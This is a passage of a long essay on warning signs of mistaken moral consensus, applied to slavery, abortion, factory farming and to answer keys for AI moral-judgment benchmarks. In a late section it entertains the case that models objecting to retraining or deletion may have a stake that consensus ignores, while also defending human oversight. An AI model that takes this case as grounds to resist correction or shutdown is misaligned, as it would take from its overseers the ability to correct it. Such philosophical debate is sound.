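Other markers were visible at the time. Anybody in 1850 could find out who was allowed to vote or testify, who profited from slavery, and which petitions Congress had refused to discuss. False belief is the hardest marker to read in advance, because the people who hold a false belief don't know it is false. But it was also the best single marker in the last section's table of ten verdicts. Without it, the rule that flags verdicts with two or more markers catches three of the five reversed verdicts instead of four, so its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, while its specificity stays at 80%.

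An examiner could instead look for beliefs that nobody has properly tested. In 1950, psychiatrists could not have known that they were wrong about gay men, but they could have noticed that they had studied hardly any outside clinics and prisons. This version of the marker will flag more beliefs that are true, since people leave many true beliefs untested.

John Stuart Mill came close to reading these markers in the case of women. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he argued that men gained from women's obedience, that women had barely begun to speak for themselves, and that nobody could know their nature while society held them back. Parliament first gave some British women the vote in national elections in 1918. So a person can read the markers half a century early, even as a member of the group that gains. Mill had help from someone in the affected group, his wife, Harriet Taylor, whom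 he credited with much of his thinking on the subject.

### Abortion from both sides

Abortion is still unsettled, but it is a good test of whether the markers are neutral, because thoughtful people on both sides can use them.

An opponent of abortion can find all four markers in the view that abortion is permissible. Ronald Reagan said in 1980 that everybody who supported abortion had already been born, so the people who judge gain from a freedom that can no longer harm them. The fetus cannot speak for itself. Most medical bodies think it cannot feel pain before about 24 weeks, but many doctors once thought that newborn babies could not feel pain either. People look away from pictures of aborted fetuses and use phrases such as "products of conception", much as Moody-Adams's torturer uses harmless-sounding names for his methods.

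A defender of abortion rights can find all four markers in the view that abortion should be a crime. Men never bear the burden of an unwanted pregnancy, and they wrote most of the American bans in the nineteenth century, when almost no women could vote. Campaigners have claimed that abortion causes breast cancer, but large studies have not found such a link. In 2024, the Texas committee that reviews the deaths of pregnant women and new mothers decided not to review deaths from 2022 and 2023, although the state's near-total ban took effect in 2022. Its chair said this would let the committee give more up-to-date advice.

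Opponents of abortion can point out that American women can vote now, and roughly a third of them think abortion should be illegal in most or all cases. Supporters of abortion rights have a reply too, since many people who look away from pictures of abortions would also look away from pictures of heart surgery.

The replies do not address the main disagreement, which is about who counts as an affected party. An affected party is anyone whose interests a verdict helps or harms. The philosopher Don Marquis argues that abortion deprives a fetus of a valuable future, so even an early fetus has a great deal to lose. Bonnie Steinbock holds that a being has no interests until it can have experiences, so an early fetus is not an affected party. Anyone applying the marker has to choose between these views first, and that choice already answers much of the moral question. It may not settle whether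 abortion is permissible, however. In 1971, Judith Jarvis Thomson granted for the sake of argument that a fetus has a right to life, and argued that a woman may still refuse it the use of her body.

This difficulty did not arise in the same way with slavery. Planters said that their slaves were happy, which admits that slaves had interests.

The religious writers who took up Appiah's three signs had no doubt that the fetus counts. The Patheos blogger thought the signs fitted abortion best but did not go through them one by one. First Things gives more of an argument, suggesting that people who gain from exploiting or disposing of others have to suppress their sense that those others matter, which would explain why grave wrongs are so hard to see at the time. It tells readers to be most suspicious when their culture ignores arguments that somebody's dignity is at stake, especially if listening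 would be inconvenient. It never mentions abortion, but says that readers will probably have a blind spot in mind by that point in the article.

A defender of abortion rights could accept this advice and think of a woman whose doctors delayed treating her miscarriage because they feared prosecution. Green, on an Oxfam blog, added different practices to Appiah's list, including tolerating mass hunger alongside mass obesity. Green was presumably already worried about poverty, and the conservative Christian about abortion, before they read Appiah.

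### Factory farming

This difficulty is less severe for factory farming, because most people who eat pigs and hens agree that the animals have interests but disagree about how much those interests count.

Consumers and meat companies gain from the practice, and the animals cannot resist it. The animals are not heard, but this tells us little because it is true of every verdict about animals. There is some evidence that consumers hold false beliefs about how the animals are treated. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group sympathetic to animals, about three-quarters of American adults said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals, but the institute estimates that about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms.

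Nancy Williams (2008), in *Affected Ignorance And Animal Suffering*, argues that moral ignorance can be chosen, or "affected". She accepts that nobody fully escapes the influence of their culture, but denies that this excuses ordinary people who never examine its conventions. She thinks the public has hardly debated factory farming, probably in part because of affected ignorance. Her remedy draws on the intellectual virtues that the philosopher James Montmarquet describes, including impartiality and the courage to consider unpopular ideas.

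Her "probably" and "in part" matter, because people may also stay silent after rejecting an argument or when they have more urgent worries. Her complaint also fits awkwardly with Appiah's first sign, which is that people have already heard the arguments. If the debate has not taken place, factory farming shows his third sign but does not clearly show his first. One could answer that people have heard the arguments since Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975 but have not discussed them. But if both a long debate and the lack of one count as warnings, every practice would show the sign.

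The strongest defence of factory farming is that it makes meat cheap, which matters most to poor families. When California banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, the price of the cuts covered by the ban rose by about a fifth. Poor shoppers are affected parties too, and they have little influence over farming rules. Keeping meat cheap is a serious reason for some intensive farming, but it does not explain why so many people misjudge how the animals live.

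### Appiah's predictions after sixteen years

In 2010, Appiah made four predictions, about prisons, industrial meat, old people in institutions and the environment, but he did not say when they would come true. Since then, American law and opinion have moved in both directions on these issues.

The number of people in state and federal prisons fell from about 1.6 million in 2010 to about 1.25 million at the end of 2023, and Congress shortened some federal sentences in 2018. But Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought the justice system was not tough enough rose from 41% in 2020 to 58% in 2023. In 2024, Californians voted for longer sentences for some thefts and drug crimes, and against a ban on forced labour in prisons. In July 2025, Congress provided $45 billion to expand immigration detention.

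The Supreme Court upheld California's pork law in 2023. The next year, Denver voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses, and voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large livestock farms by a wide margin. In July 2025, the federal government sued California over its rules on eggs. Americans now eat more meat per person than they did in 2010.

Protection for the elderly has made even less progress. The federal government set minimum staffing levels for nursing homes in 2024, but in July 2025 Congress blocked their enforcement until 2034.

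Opinion on the environment has moved in the direction Appiah predicted. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who think the country spends too little on protecting the environment rose from 57% in 2010 to 66% in 2024. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. But the United States left the Paris climate agreement for the second time in January 2026.

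None of this refutes Appiah, since he was writing about future generations and sixteen years is less than one generation. But almost nothing could refute him yet, which is a problem. He predicted moral condemnation, so his predictions should be judged mainly by what people think is wrong. For example, a prediction could count as successful if, by 2060, three-quarters of Americans think the practice, as it existed in 2010, was seriously wrong. "The environment" would need a narrower description, because most people already condemned some kinds of pollution in 2010.

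We would also need a list of practices that people disputed in 2010 but that did not show his signs. If later generations condemned those just as often, the signs would not have improved the predictions. Even with that list, four predictions are too few, because a person tossing a coin for each would get all four right one time in 16.

### Forecasting opinion with language models

Surveys give quicker answers than history, and researchers have begun using language models to predict survey responses. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained models on the answers of 68,846 Americans to the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. The models could estimate what people would have said in years when the survey left a question out. Filling gaps in past data is easier than forecasting.

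ProgressGym, a 2024 project that used texts from 1221 to 2022, was an early attempt at something more ambitious, since one of its tasks is to predict later values from earlier ones. But the researchers made its historical models by giving a modern model further training on old texts, so the "thirteenth-century" model may still contain information about the fourteenth century.

In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) gave a model survey results up to a certain year, asked it to predict a later, withheld result, and compared its answer with those of simple methods, such as assuming no change or extending a straight line. In one test, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family predicted the 2024 answers to 16 questions from results up to 2010. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. According to his table, it got the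 direction of change right on 14 questions, though he counts 15.

The model's training text ran until September 2021, so it may have covered most of the change the model was predicting. The model does not seem to have simply repeated survey results from that text, since it predicted that 37% of Americans would say in 2024 that the country spent too little on race issues, although the figure had already reached 56% in 2018. But text about events such as the legalisation of marijuana could have helped its predictions in other ways.

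Ghenis therefore ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who said gay sex was "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% chance that the figure would fall between 66% and 72%. The actual figure was 55%, so the prediction was off by 14 points, twice the error of assuming no change from 2021.

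Ghenis suspects that the fall is temporary, and points to a polarised election year and to the survey's move from interviews to the web, where people may answer more frankly. The move to the web does not explain the fall well, because by his account the survey was mainly online in both 2022 and 2024, and the figure was still 61% in 2022. The fall was as large among people under 30 as in any other age group. Nobody knows yet whether the fall will last, but an examiner in 2021 could easily have mistaken the trend up to then for a settled verdict.

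He concludes that we should ask what people would value if they were prosperous, well informed and free from manipulation. As evidence that prosperity matters, he notes that 67% of the richest quarter of Americans accepted gay sex in 2024, compared with 43% of the poorest. (This does not fit Robin Hanson's claim that, within a country, rich people are no more likely than poor people to hold such values.) But nobody can check a forecast about conditions that never occur, and the main advantage of forecasts is that they can be checked. His models also only continued past trends, so they don't show whether the markers help. To test that, a researcher could give one model the past figures and the markers for each question, give another the figures alone, and compare their errors.

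### Models trained only on old texts

A model trained only on text written before a certain date has no information about how later disputes ended, so it is useful for scoring markers without knowledge of the outcome. Several research groups have recently built such models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one trained on English text published before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's outputs treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels.

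Levine and colleagues found, though, that later material had slipped into talkie's training text, so the model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. They also used modern Claude models to help train it to hold a conversation, which they say inevitably influenced its behaviour.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took stricter precautions. They trained their model on texts from 1700 to 1913, then taught it to answer questions using replies made almost entirely of words from historical passages. It still showed some knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced the leak to a publication that began before 1913 and ran for decades, which the library had catalogued under its first year. Such leaks were rare, and none of the models they tested showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of later events. But they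 warn that later social values may also have leaked in, which is harder to detect. Leaked values matter more than leaked facts when the model is used to test moral judgment.

The models trained on old texts are also not very capable. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. On questions of knowledge and inference, the conversational version of talkie scored 23% when it answered freely, while GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, scored 96%. But GPT-6 Astra's training data includes what happened later, and *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to behave as if it lived in the past does not reliably remove that knowledge. *Chronologic* also found that modern models sometimes exaggerate, making women in nineteenth-century dialogue far too pious.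 A model that exaggerates the past in this way would probably find markers everywhere.

A model trained on old texts also doesn't represent everyone who lived then. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) notes that 1930 is only the latest date in talkie's training text, so its answers may mix the opinions of several generations. Underwood and colleagues add that published writing mostly records the experience of elites. Slaves and labourers published little, so their views are scarce in the training text.

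Researchers can still get moral verdicts from these models. Yakura and colleagues adapted 12 statements from old opinion surveys, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her, and prompted talkie to classify each as good or bad and give reasons. After participants tried to predict its answers, their average rating of how much people a century ago cared about being kind and honest fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. The researchers warn that talkie's answers do not establish what people in 1930 believed.

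### A blind test

A fair test of the markers would keep the person or model that scores them from knowing what happened next. It could work as follows:

1. Historians choose a date and a source, such as a legal code, and take every moral verdict in it.
2. They collect documents about each verdict from before that date, including any from the people it affected, and remove later introductions and footnotes.
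3. Coders score the four markers from these documents alone, using written rules, and quote the passage that supports each "yes". Two coders score every verdict independently.
4. Other historians, who have not seen the scores, record whether the society had rejected each verdict a hundred years later.
5. The researchers publish their predictions before they put the two sets of records together.

Human coders cannot forget that slavery ended, but most could judge minor offences in the Tang Code without knowing what became of them. Historians could also disguise names and places. For famous cases, a model trained only on old texts is the better choice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) introduces a Classical Chinese model of the same name, trained on pre-modern works. If its training data really stops in 1840, the model could score foot-binding using only texts written at least half a century before the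 custom began to collapse.

Such a model should read the documents the historians supply, because its memory is poor. It should also answer factual questions, such as who could testify and who received the money. A model trained on southern newspapers from the 1850s might well say that slaves were contented, because it would have learned the same false beliefs as the people it was judging.

The test would need to be large. If the markers flagged 80% of 50 reversed verdicts, their true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 69% and 91%. If only one verdict in ten is reversed, finding 50 would mean scoring 500 verdicts. The markers would also have to predict reversals better than simpler rules, such as flagging every verdict about a low-status group.

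A second group of coders should score the same documents after learning the outcomes. If they find many more markers in the reversed verdicts than the blind coders did, hindsight has probably created part of the pattern that philosophers have noticed.

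## Screening the test cases for an AI moral judge

An examiner testing an AI model this year can't wait to see which moral verdicts last, but she could use the markers to screen her existing answer key. A screen is a rule that removes or sets aside settled cases that show one or more markers. Whether she should use one depends on what existing tests already filter out and how much screening would change the scores.

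### How current tests choose their answers

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, the collection of more than 130,000 examples from which Machidon and colleagues later drew their 500 scenarios. Hendrycks's team wanted clear-cut cases rather than dilemmas. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write short stories in which the narrator does something clearly wrong or something not clearly wrong. Several workers then labelled each story again, and the team discarded stories with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

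The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement, and removed highly political or sexual ones. Vickers's test for scientific facts has the same 95% threshold but also requires a diverse community. The workers for ETHICS were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Annotators in India matched 93.9% of the answers to the commonsense questions.

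Voters on the forum hear only one side. When a poster describes a quarrel with his sister, for example, she has no chance to reply, so the verdict would fail Rawls's condition that everyone concerned can put their case. Her missing reply matters less than it may seem, because the test is about the story as written, but the poster also chooses which facts to include in that story.

On these questions, the best of the 2020 models averaged 71% on the ordinary test set and 48% on a harder one. Machidon and colleagues found that leading models now match the majority answer about as often as people match each other.

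*JETHICS* (2025) is a Japanese collection with categories similar to those in ETHICS, including almost 20,000 examples of commonsense morality. An examiner could compare the two, because a verdict that appears in both is less likely to come from a fault found in only one society. However, both societies may have the same fault, since pigs, for example, have no say in the moral consensus of either country.

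Some researchers no longer assume that the majority is right. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) used more than 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people, who had marked which moral values, such as fairness or loyalty, a text expressed. The researchers estimated each annotator's reliability and gave more weight to the reliable ones. But they had no independent record of the right answers, so an annotator's estimated reliability depended largely on how well she agreed with the others.

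The same method could go badly wrong with moral verdicts. Suppose it estimates that two annotators are right 90% of the time and that a third, who often disagrees with them, is right 60% of the time. The first two call a practice acceptable and the third calls it wrong. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the practice is acceptable is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 98%.

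The figure would have been about 99% without the third annotator, so her dissent barely changes it. Yet she may be the only one of the three who has lived under the practice.

*MoReBench* (2025) marks the reasoning in a response, not its conclusion. For its 1,000 dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria describing what good reasoning should include or avoid. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and an AI model checks which ones a response meets. To check whether the criteria favoured one side, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not significant.

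Where reasonable people disagree, this is fairer than a list of verdicts, but the criteria still take a position on some questions. They are meant partly to penalise illegal advice. In 1850, when Congress strengthened the law against helping runaway slaves, such criteria would have penalised advice to a Bostonian to hide one. The researchers also filtered out scenarios containing discrimination, vulgarity and other undesirable content. They had reasons to do this, but it may have removed some of the cases where a society's treatment of an unpopular group is most questionable.

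All these methods measure how many people agree with a verdict, or how consistently they agree, but not whether those people stood to gain or whom they left out. An agreement filter would have kept the Roman verdict that slavery was acceptable and discarded the verdict on any practice whose victims had managed to make it controversial.

### What a screen does to the scores

Suppose an answer key has 200 cases and gives the wrong verdict on 20. The markers have a sensitivity of 0.7, so they flag 14 of the 20 wrong cases. Their specificity is 0.8, so they also flag 36 of the 180 sound ones. If the examiner drops every flagged case, 150 are left, and 6 of these are wrong.

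A judge that was right about everything would score 90% on the original test, because it would lose a mark for each mistake in the answer key. It would score 96% on the screened test. A conformist judge, which repeats the consensus, would score 100% on both.

*Author's illustration: a key of 200 cases with 20 wrong verdicts, screened with specificity 0.8*

| Sensitivity | Cases left | Wrong keys left | Share wrong | Correct judge | Conformist judge |
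|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 200 | 20 | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 150 | 6 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 158 | 14 | 8.9% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 160 | 16 | 10% | 90% | 100% |

If e is the share of keys that are wrong, s the sensitivity and p the specificity, the share of wrong keys after screening is

e(1−s) / [e(1−s) + (1−e)p].

The screen multiplies the odds that a key is wrong by (1−s)/p. In the first example, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:24. The screen helps only if s and p add up to more than 1. In the last row of the table they add up to exactly 1, so the examiner discards 40 cases without improving the key. If the sensitivity were any lower, the screened key would be worse than the original.

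These numbers are invented, and better ones would be hard to get. In the earlier table of ten verdicts, a threshold of two or more markers gave 80% for both figures, but those cases were hand-picked, and the figures measured how well the markers found reversed verdicts. The examiner needs to know how well the markers find wrong verdicts, including those that nobody has reversed yet, and she has no list of wrong verdicts to check against.

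The benefit also depends on how many mistakes the key contains. If only 4 of the 200 verdicts were wrong, the same screen would remove about 3 wrong cases along with 39 sound ones.

In the first example, dropping the flagged cases is better than reversing their answers, because 36 of the 50 flagged verdicts are sound. Reversing all 50 would correct 14 mistakes but create 36 new ones, raising the number of errors in the answer key from 20 to 42.

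The screen therefore makes the test less unfair to a judge with better moral insight than the examiner, but it can't identify such a judge. To do that, the examiner would need cases where she knew the consensus was wrong. She could use cases where a past consensus was wrong, such as slavery, but today's consensus also condemns slavery, so a conformist judge would pass too.

### Models trained to respect the consensus

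Developers have good reasons to make their models somewhat conformist. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values Anthropic tries to give its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to keep a strong default of respecting basic norms that most people share, such as opposition to murder, torture and exploitation. If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with those norms, Claude should treat this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however persuasive each step looks. The rule applies mainly to Claude's actions, and Claude may still reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics.

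This seems a sensible rule for action, because training can leave a model with mistaken values and users may try to argue it into doing harm. The norms are also very general, and general norms have lasted better than particular verdicts. An abolitionist could have appealed to the norm against exploitation, but a planter would have replied that slavery was not exploitation. A cautious model trained on the writing of the planter's society might have agreed with him. Anthropic expects that parts of its current thinking will later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong".

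In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) worries more about the opposite danger, that AI systems will lock in the moral beliefs of people alive now. He thinks people should hand over important decisions to AI systems only if the systems sometimes disagree with people about morality and are willing to revise their moral views. Such a system would lose marks on an agreement test whenever one of its unusual views came up.

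The two positions are partly compatible, because a model could hold an unpopular view and still act cautiously. An examiner could test for this by asking a model separately what it thinks about a case and what it would do, since a single score for agreement combines the two.

### What the test loses

In most of the 36 sound cases that the screen removes, one person had power over another or the affected party, such as an infant or an animal, could not speak, so the removed cases are not a random sample.

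Suppose 30 of the 200 cases concern infants, animals or people with severe dementia, and the screen drops them all. A model that gets all 30 wrong would lose 15 percentage points on the original test but none on the screened one. The examiner might then approve it for use in a nursing home. If developers also use the screened test in training, the model will have no such cases to learn from.

The remaining cases mostly involve equals, such as friends who break promises and colleagues who take credit for each other's work. A strict screen may therefore give the examiner an answer key she can trust but leave her with a test that hardly any recent model fails, as Cholbi's point about moral presumptions suggests.

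The markers can also be hard to apply to individual stories, because they fit rules and institutions more naturally. One example in ETHICS is about a man who sees someone running for a lift and presses the button to close the doors. No group has gained from the common view of this act, so asking who benefits from that view does not help to screen the story. The examiner first has to work out which rule the story depends on. A story about a shoplifter might depend on the rule against theft, which is probably sound, or on a view about what shoplifters deserve, which may not be.

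### Other uses for flagged cases

The examiner could keep the flagged cases but give each one half a mark. In the example with 200 cases, a judge that was right about everything would then score 162 out of 175, or about 93%, which is between its scores with and without the full screen. This keeps some information about neglected groups, but the conformist judge still scores 100%. No choice of weights can change this, because the key lists the consensus verdict as correct in every case that counts.

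She could also report the flagged cases separately. If a model agrees with the key on 97% of the unflagged cases but only 70% of the flagged ones, someone should read the cases on which it disagreed. The model may have a serious fault, or the key may be wrong. Skorski and Landowska did something similar on a small scale for moral language. They looked at posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the human annotators, and an independent expert thought the models were right in most of them. But deciding whether a post mentions fairness is much easier than deciding what is fair, so an expert's opinion would settle fewer of the examiner's cases.

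The most promising option is to give no marks for the verdict in a flagged case and grade only the reasoning. The markers could then supply some of the criteria:

- Does the response say who gains from the usual verdict and who can enforce it?
- Does it identify everyone who might be affected, and look for evidence of what they want or feel?
- Does it name the factual claims on which the verdict depends, and say how well anyone has tested them?
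- Does it notice when somebody has avoided or suppressed relevant information?

If a model were asked whether it is acceptable to eat pork from a factory farm, its answer would get marks for including three points: that the verdict depends partly on what pigs feel, that there is evidence about this, and that cheap meat matters to poor families. It would get no marks for the yes or no itself.

A model could learn to recite these points without using them. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their survey that checked whether a model's stated reasons were the basis of its verdict. The examiner could check this by presenting the same farm twice, once with strong evidence that the pigs suffer and once with strong evidence that they do not. If the model says that suffering is decisive but gives the same verdict both times, its stated reasons probably had little influence on the verdict.

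### Who applies the screen

The people who write an answer key are badly placed to screen it, because they share whatever assumptions led to its mistakes. If the developer of the model under test screens the key instead, it could raise the model's score by finding warning signs in the questions the model fails. The examiner can prevent this by deciding which cases to flag before anyone sees the model's answers.

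Even an honest screener has to decide who counts as an affected party, and each side in the abortion debate can find all four markers in the other's position. It would help if several people with different moral views, including some from the groups the verdicts concern, flagged the cases independently. Their disagreements would also show which markers depend on a contested view about who counts.

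AI models could do some of this work. Much of it involves finding out who profits from a practice, who had a vote and which laws restricted information, and a model can search records faster than a person. There is also some evidence that models think of considerations people leave out. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had 11 models write their own criteria for *MoReBench* dilemmas and compared these with the philosophers' criteria in 100 cases. They counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' list.

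That comparison relied partly on the judgment of GPT-5.4, which was also one of the 11 models and whose own lists had the highest ratio of new points to missing ones. A longer list also isn't necessarily better. And a point that is new to one philosopher may be familiar to the culture whose writing trained the model. A model trained in a society where nobody questioned slavery could have added many thoughtful points about how masters should treat their slaves.

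Using several models offers less protection than it seems to. Machidon and colleagues found that their three leading models gave the same verdict in 91% of comparisons, slightly more than human annotators (88%). The gap was larger for the moral principles cited in commonsense cases, where overlap was 0.69 among models, 0.42 among annotators, and 0.35 between models and annotators, with 1 meaning identical choices. The models came from three companies but may have learned from much the same text. If all three fail to flag a case, that is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

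### Verdicts about AI systems

Future answer keys may include cases about how people should treat AI systems. One question might be whether a company may retrain a model that objects, or delete one that asks to be kept. Such questions are rare now. Snoswell and colleagues found that all but 8 of the 69 papers they reviewed tested models on moral problems that a human would face.

If most people came to agree that developers may do as they like with their models, that consensus could show several markers. Developers gain from it and can enforce it. Anthropic says that Claude is central to its commercial success. AI systems have no vote and no seat on any body that decides the question, although Anthropic says that several Claude models contributed to the constitution. The factual beliefs behind the consensus are also largely untested. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has any kind of consciousness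 or moral status. If a company refused to investigate, the marker for chosen ignorance would be present as well.

An examiner cannot solve the problem by asking the models. Anthropic says that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, so Claude's statement that it is content with its treatment would be weak evidence. Bernard Williams discounted agreement produced by the power it is supposed to justify, and a model's agreement with its developer is an unusually clear example. A model's complaint would also be weak evidence, because models are trained on much fiction in which robots complain.

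The markers also apply only if there is somebody to hear. If AI systems have no interests, we leave nobody out by failing to consult them, just as we leave nobody out by failing to consult a dishwasher. The same difficulty arose with early fetuses, and the markers cannot resolve it.

The warning signs also don't show that a flagged verdict is wrong. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Its reason is that training is imperfect and people need to be able to find and correct Claude's mistakes. Anthropic benefits from this arrangement, but the arrangement may still be right, just as parents' authority over toddlers may be right even though parents benefit from it. An examiner still should not treat the question as settled merely because developers and their models agree about it. If models have interests, they too have a stake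 in the answer, so neither side is a disinterested judge.

### Grading competence instead

Many researchers would rather test whether a model reasons well about morality than whether it agrees with an answer key. Julia Haas and her colleagues argued for this in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance from moral competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them teaches. A model shows moral performance if it gives appropriate answers, and moral competence if it gives them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

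Models have read most of the published test questions and the commentary on them, so they can perform well from memory. The researchers therefore want examiners to use new questions and ask each one in several forms. Some models have given opposite answers to the same question when the format changed from multiple choice to a short written response. Examiners should also vary the details of a case. A competent judge would say that lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but would change its verdict if the lie hid plans for a surprise party and keep it if only the day of the week changed.

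An examiner can catch some mistakes without knowing the right verdict by checking whether a model's verdicts are consistent. If a model condemns a lie on Monday and excuses the same lie on Tuesday, one of those verdicts must be wrong. But the examiner still has to decide which details should affect the verdict. Tang law punished masters lightly for killing their slaves, so a Tang official might have changed the victim from a free man to a slave and marked a model down for giving the same verdict.

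Snoswell and colleagues describe a competent judge as a reasonable one, who reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Somebody has to set the acceptable range. In Rome it would have covered many opinions about how to treat slaves, but probably not the opinion that nobody should own one. The requirement to treat similar cases alike depends less on the consensus, but a planter who thought Africans were relevantly different could still have met it.

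Some members of the same group have tried to measure competence directly. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that predicts popular moral verdicts to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. That system would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger, and nobody would say it understood arithmetic.

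In one study, researchers asked six models and some ordinary people which features of a case mattered, how much and why, what they concluded, and what else they would need to know. About 590 members of the public then compared pairs of answers without being asked whether they agreed with the verdicts. On 12 published cases, the models did at least as well as the ordinary people on every question. On 12 new cases, which mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than the ordinary people at picking out what mattered. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The method also depends partly on the moral consensus, because the raters had to decide which answer had picked out the important features. Raters in a slave society, for example, might have considered a slave's wishes irrelevant.

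Expert criteria can also be faulty. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the sets of criteria in *MoReBench* broke the benchmark's own rule about how general they should be. When they rewrote those sets to follow the rule, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points. Correcting all 20 wrong verdicts in the imaginary key of 200 cases would raise the perfect judge's score by 10 points. When Zhu and Lazar gave three leading models the same task as the philosophers, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while their ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. This suggests that the original test underestimated what the models knew, but the comparison only measures agreement with philosophers about which considerations matter.

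### A dispute about right answers

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes two ways to make AI systems better at moral philosophy than people are. In one, human philosophers grade AI models on how well they reason, developers use the grades to improve the models, and the improved models grade the next generation. At every step the graders should assess competence, "not agreement". The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and a reader commenting on the essay saw no reason to believe they can.

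Aristotle's defence of slavery is a problem for the ladder too, because a grader who looked only at skill would have passed him. The essay partly allows for this by counting a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as evidence of bad reasoning. But then the grader again needs an answer key to know which conclusions are sufficiently wrong.

The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several superintelligent systems to follow different rules of reasoning, such as giving more or less weight to intuition. Developers would see which rules worked best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics or forecasting, and then put moral questions to the systems that followed those rules. This avoids the need for a moral answer key, but good forecasting may not require the same habits of thought as good moral judgment. The essay acknowledges this objection,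 and also that a system may need to start with the right moral intuitions.

In the comments on Forethought's site, one reader responded to the objection and suggested also checking the systems on philosophical questions where we are already confident of the answer. The objector thought this was an improvement but not enough. We can also ask whether a system's basic rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves, which involves more than extrapolating from labeled examples. Calling the plausible rules "right answers" too would not tell us how to assign the labels.

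The markers could help with the suggestion in the reply, because we can use them to check our confidence before we rely on it. If we are confident that a practice is acceptable, we can ask whether we profit from it and whether we have heard from the people it affects. The markers do not help much with the deeper question of which rules of reasoning are plausible, because anyone who uses them has already accepted one such rule, that people judge better when they have less to gain and know more about those they affect.

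Another commenter thought that moral progress usually comes from evidence about the world, not from thinking alone. The trials of anaesthesia for newborns partly support this. A good test would therefore include cases where the best response is to get more information before giving a verdict. Only 3 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information.
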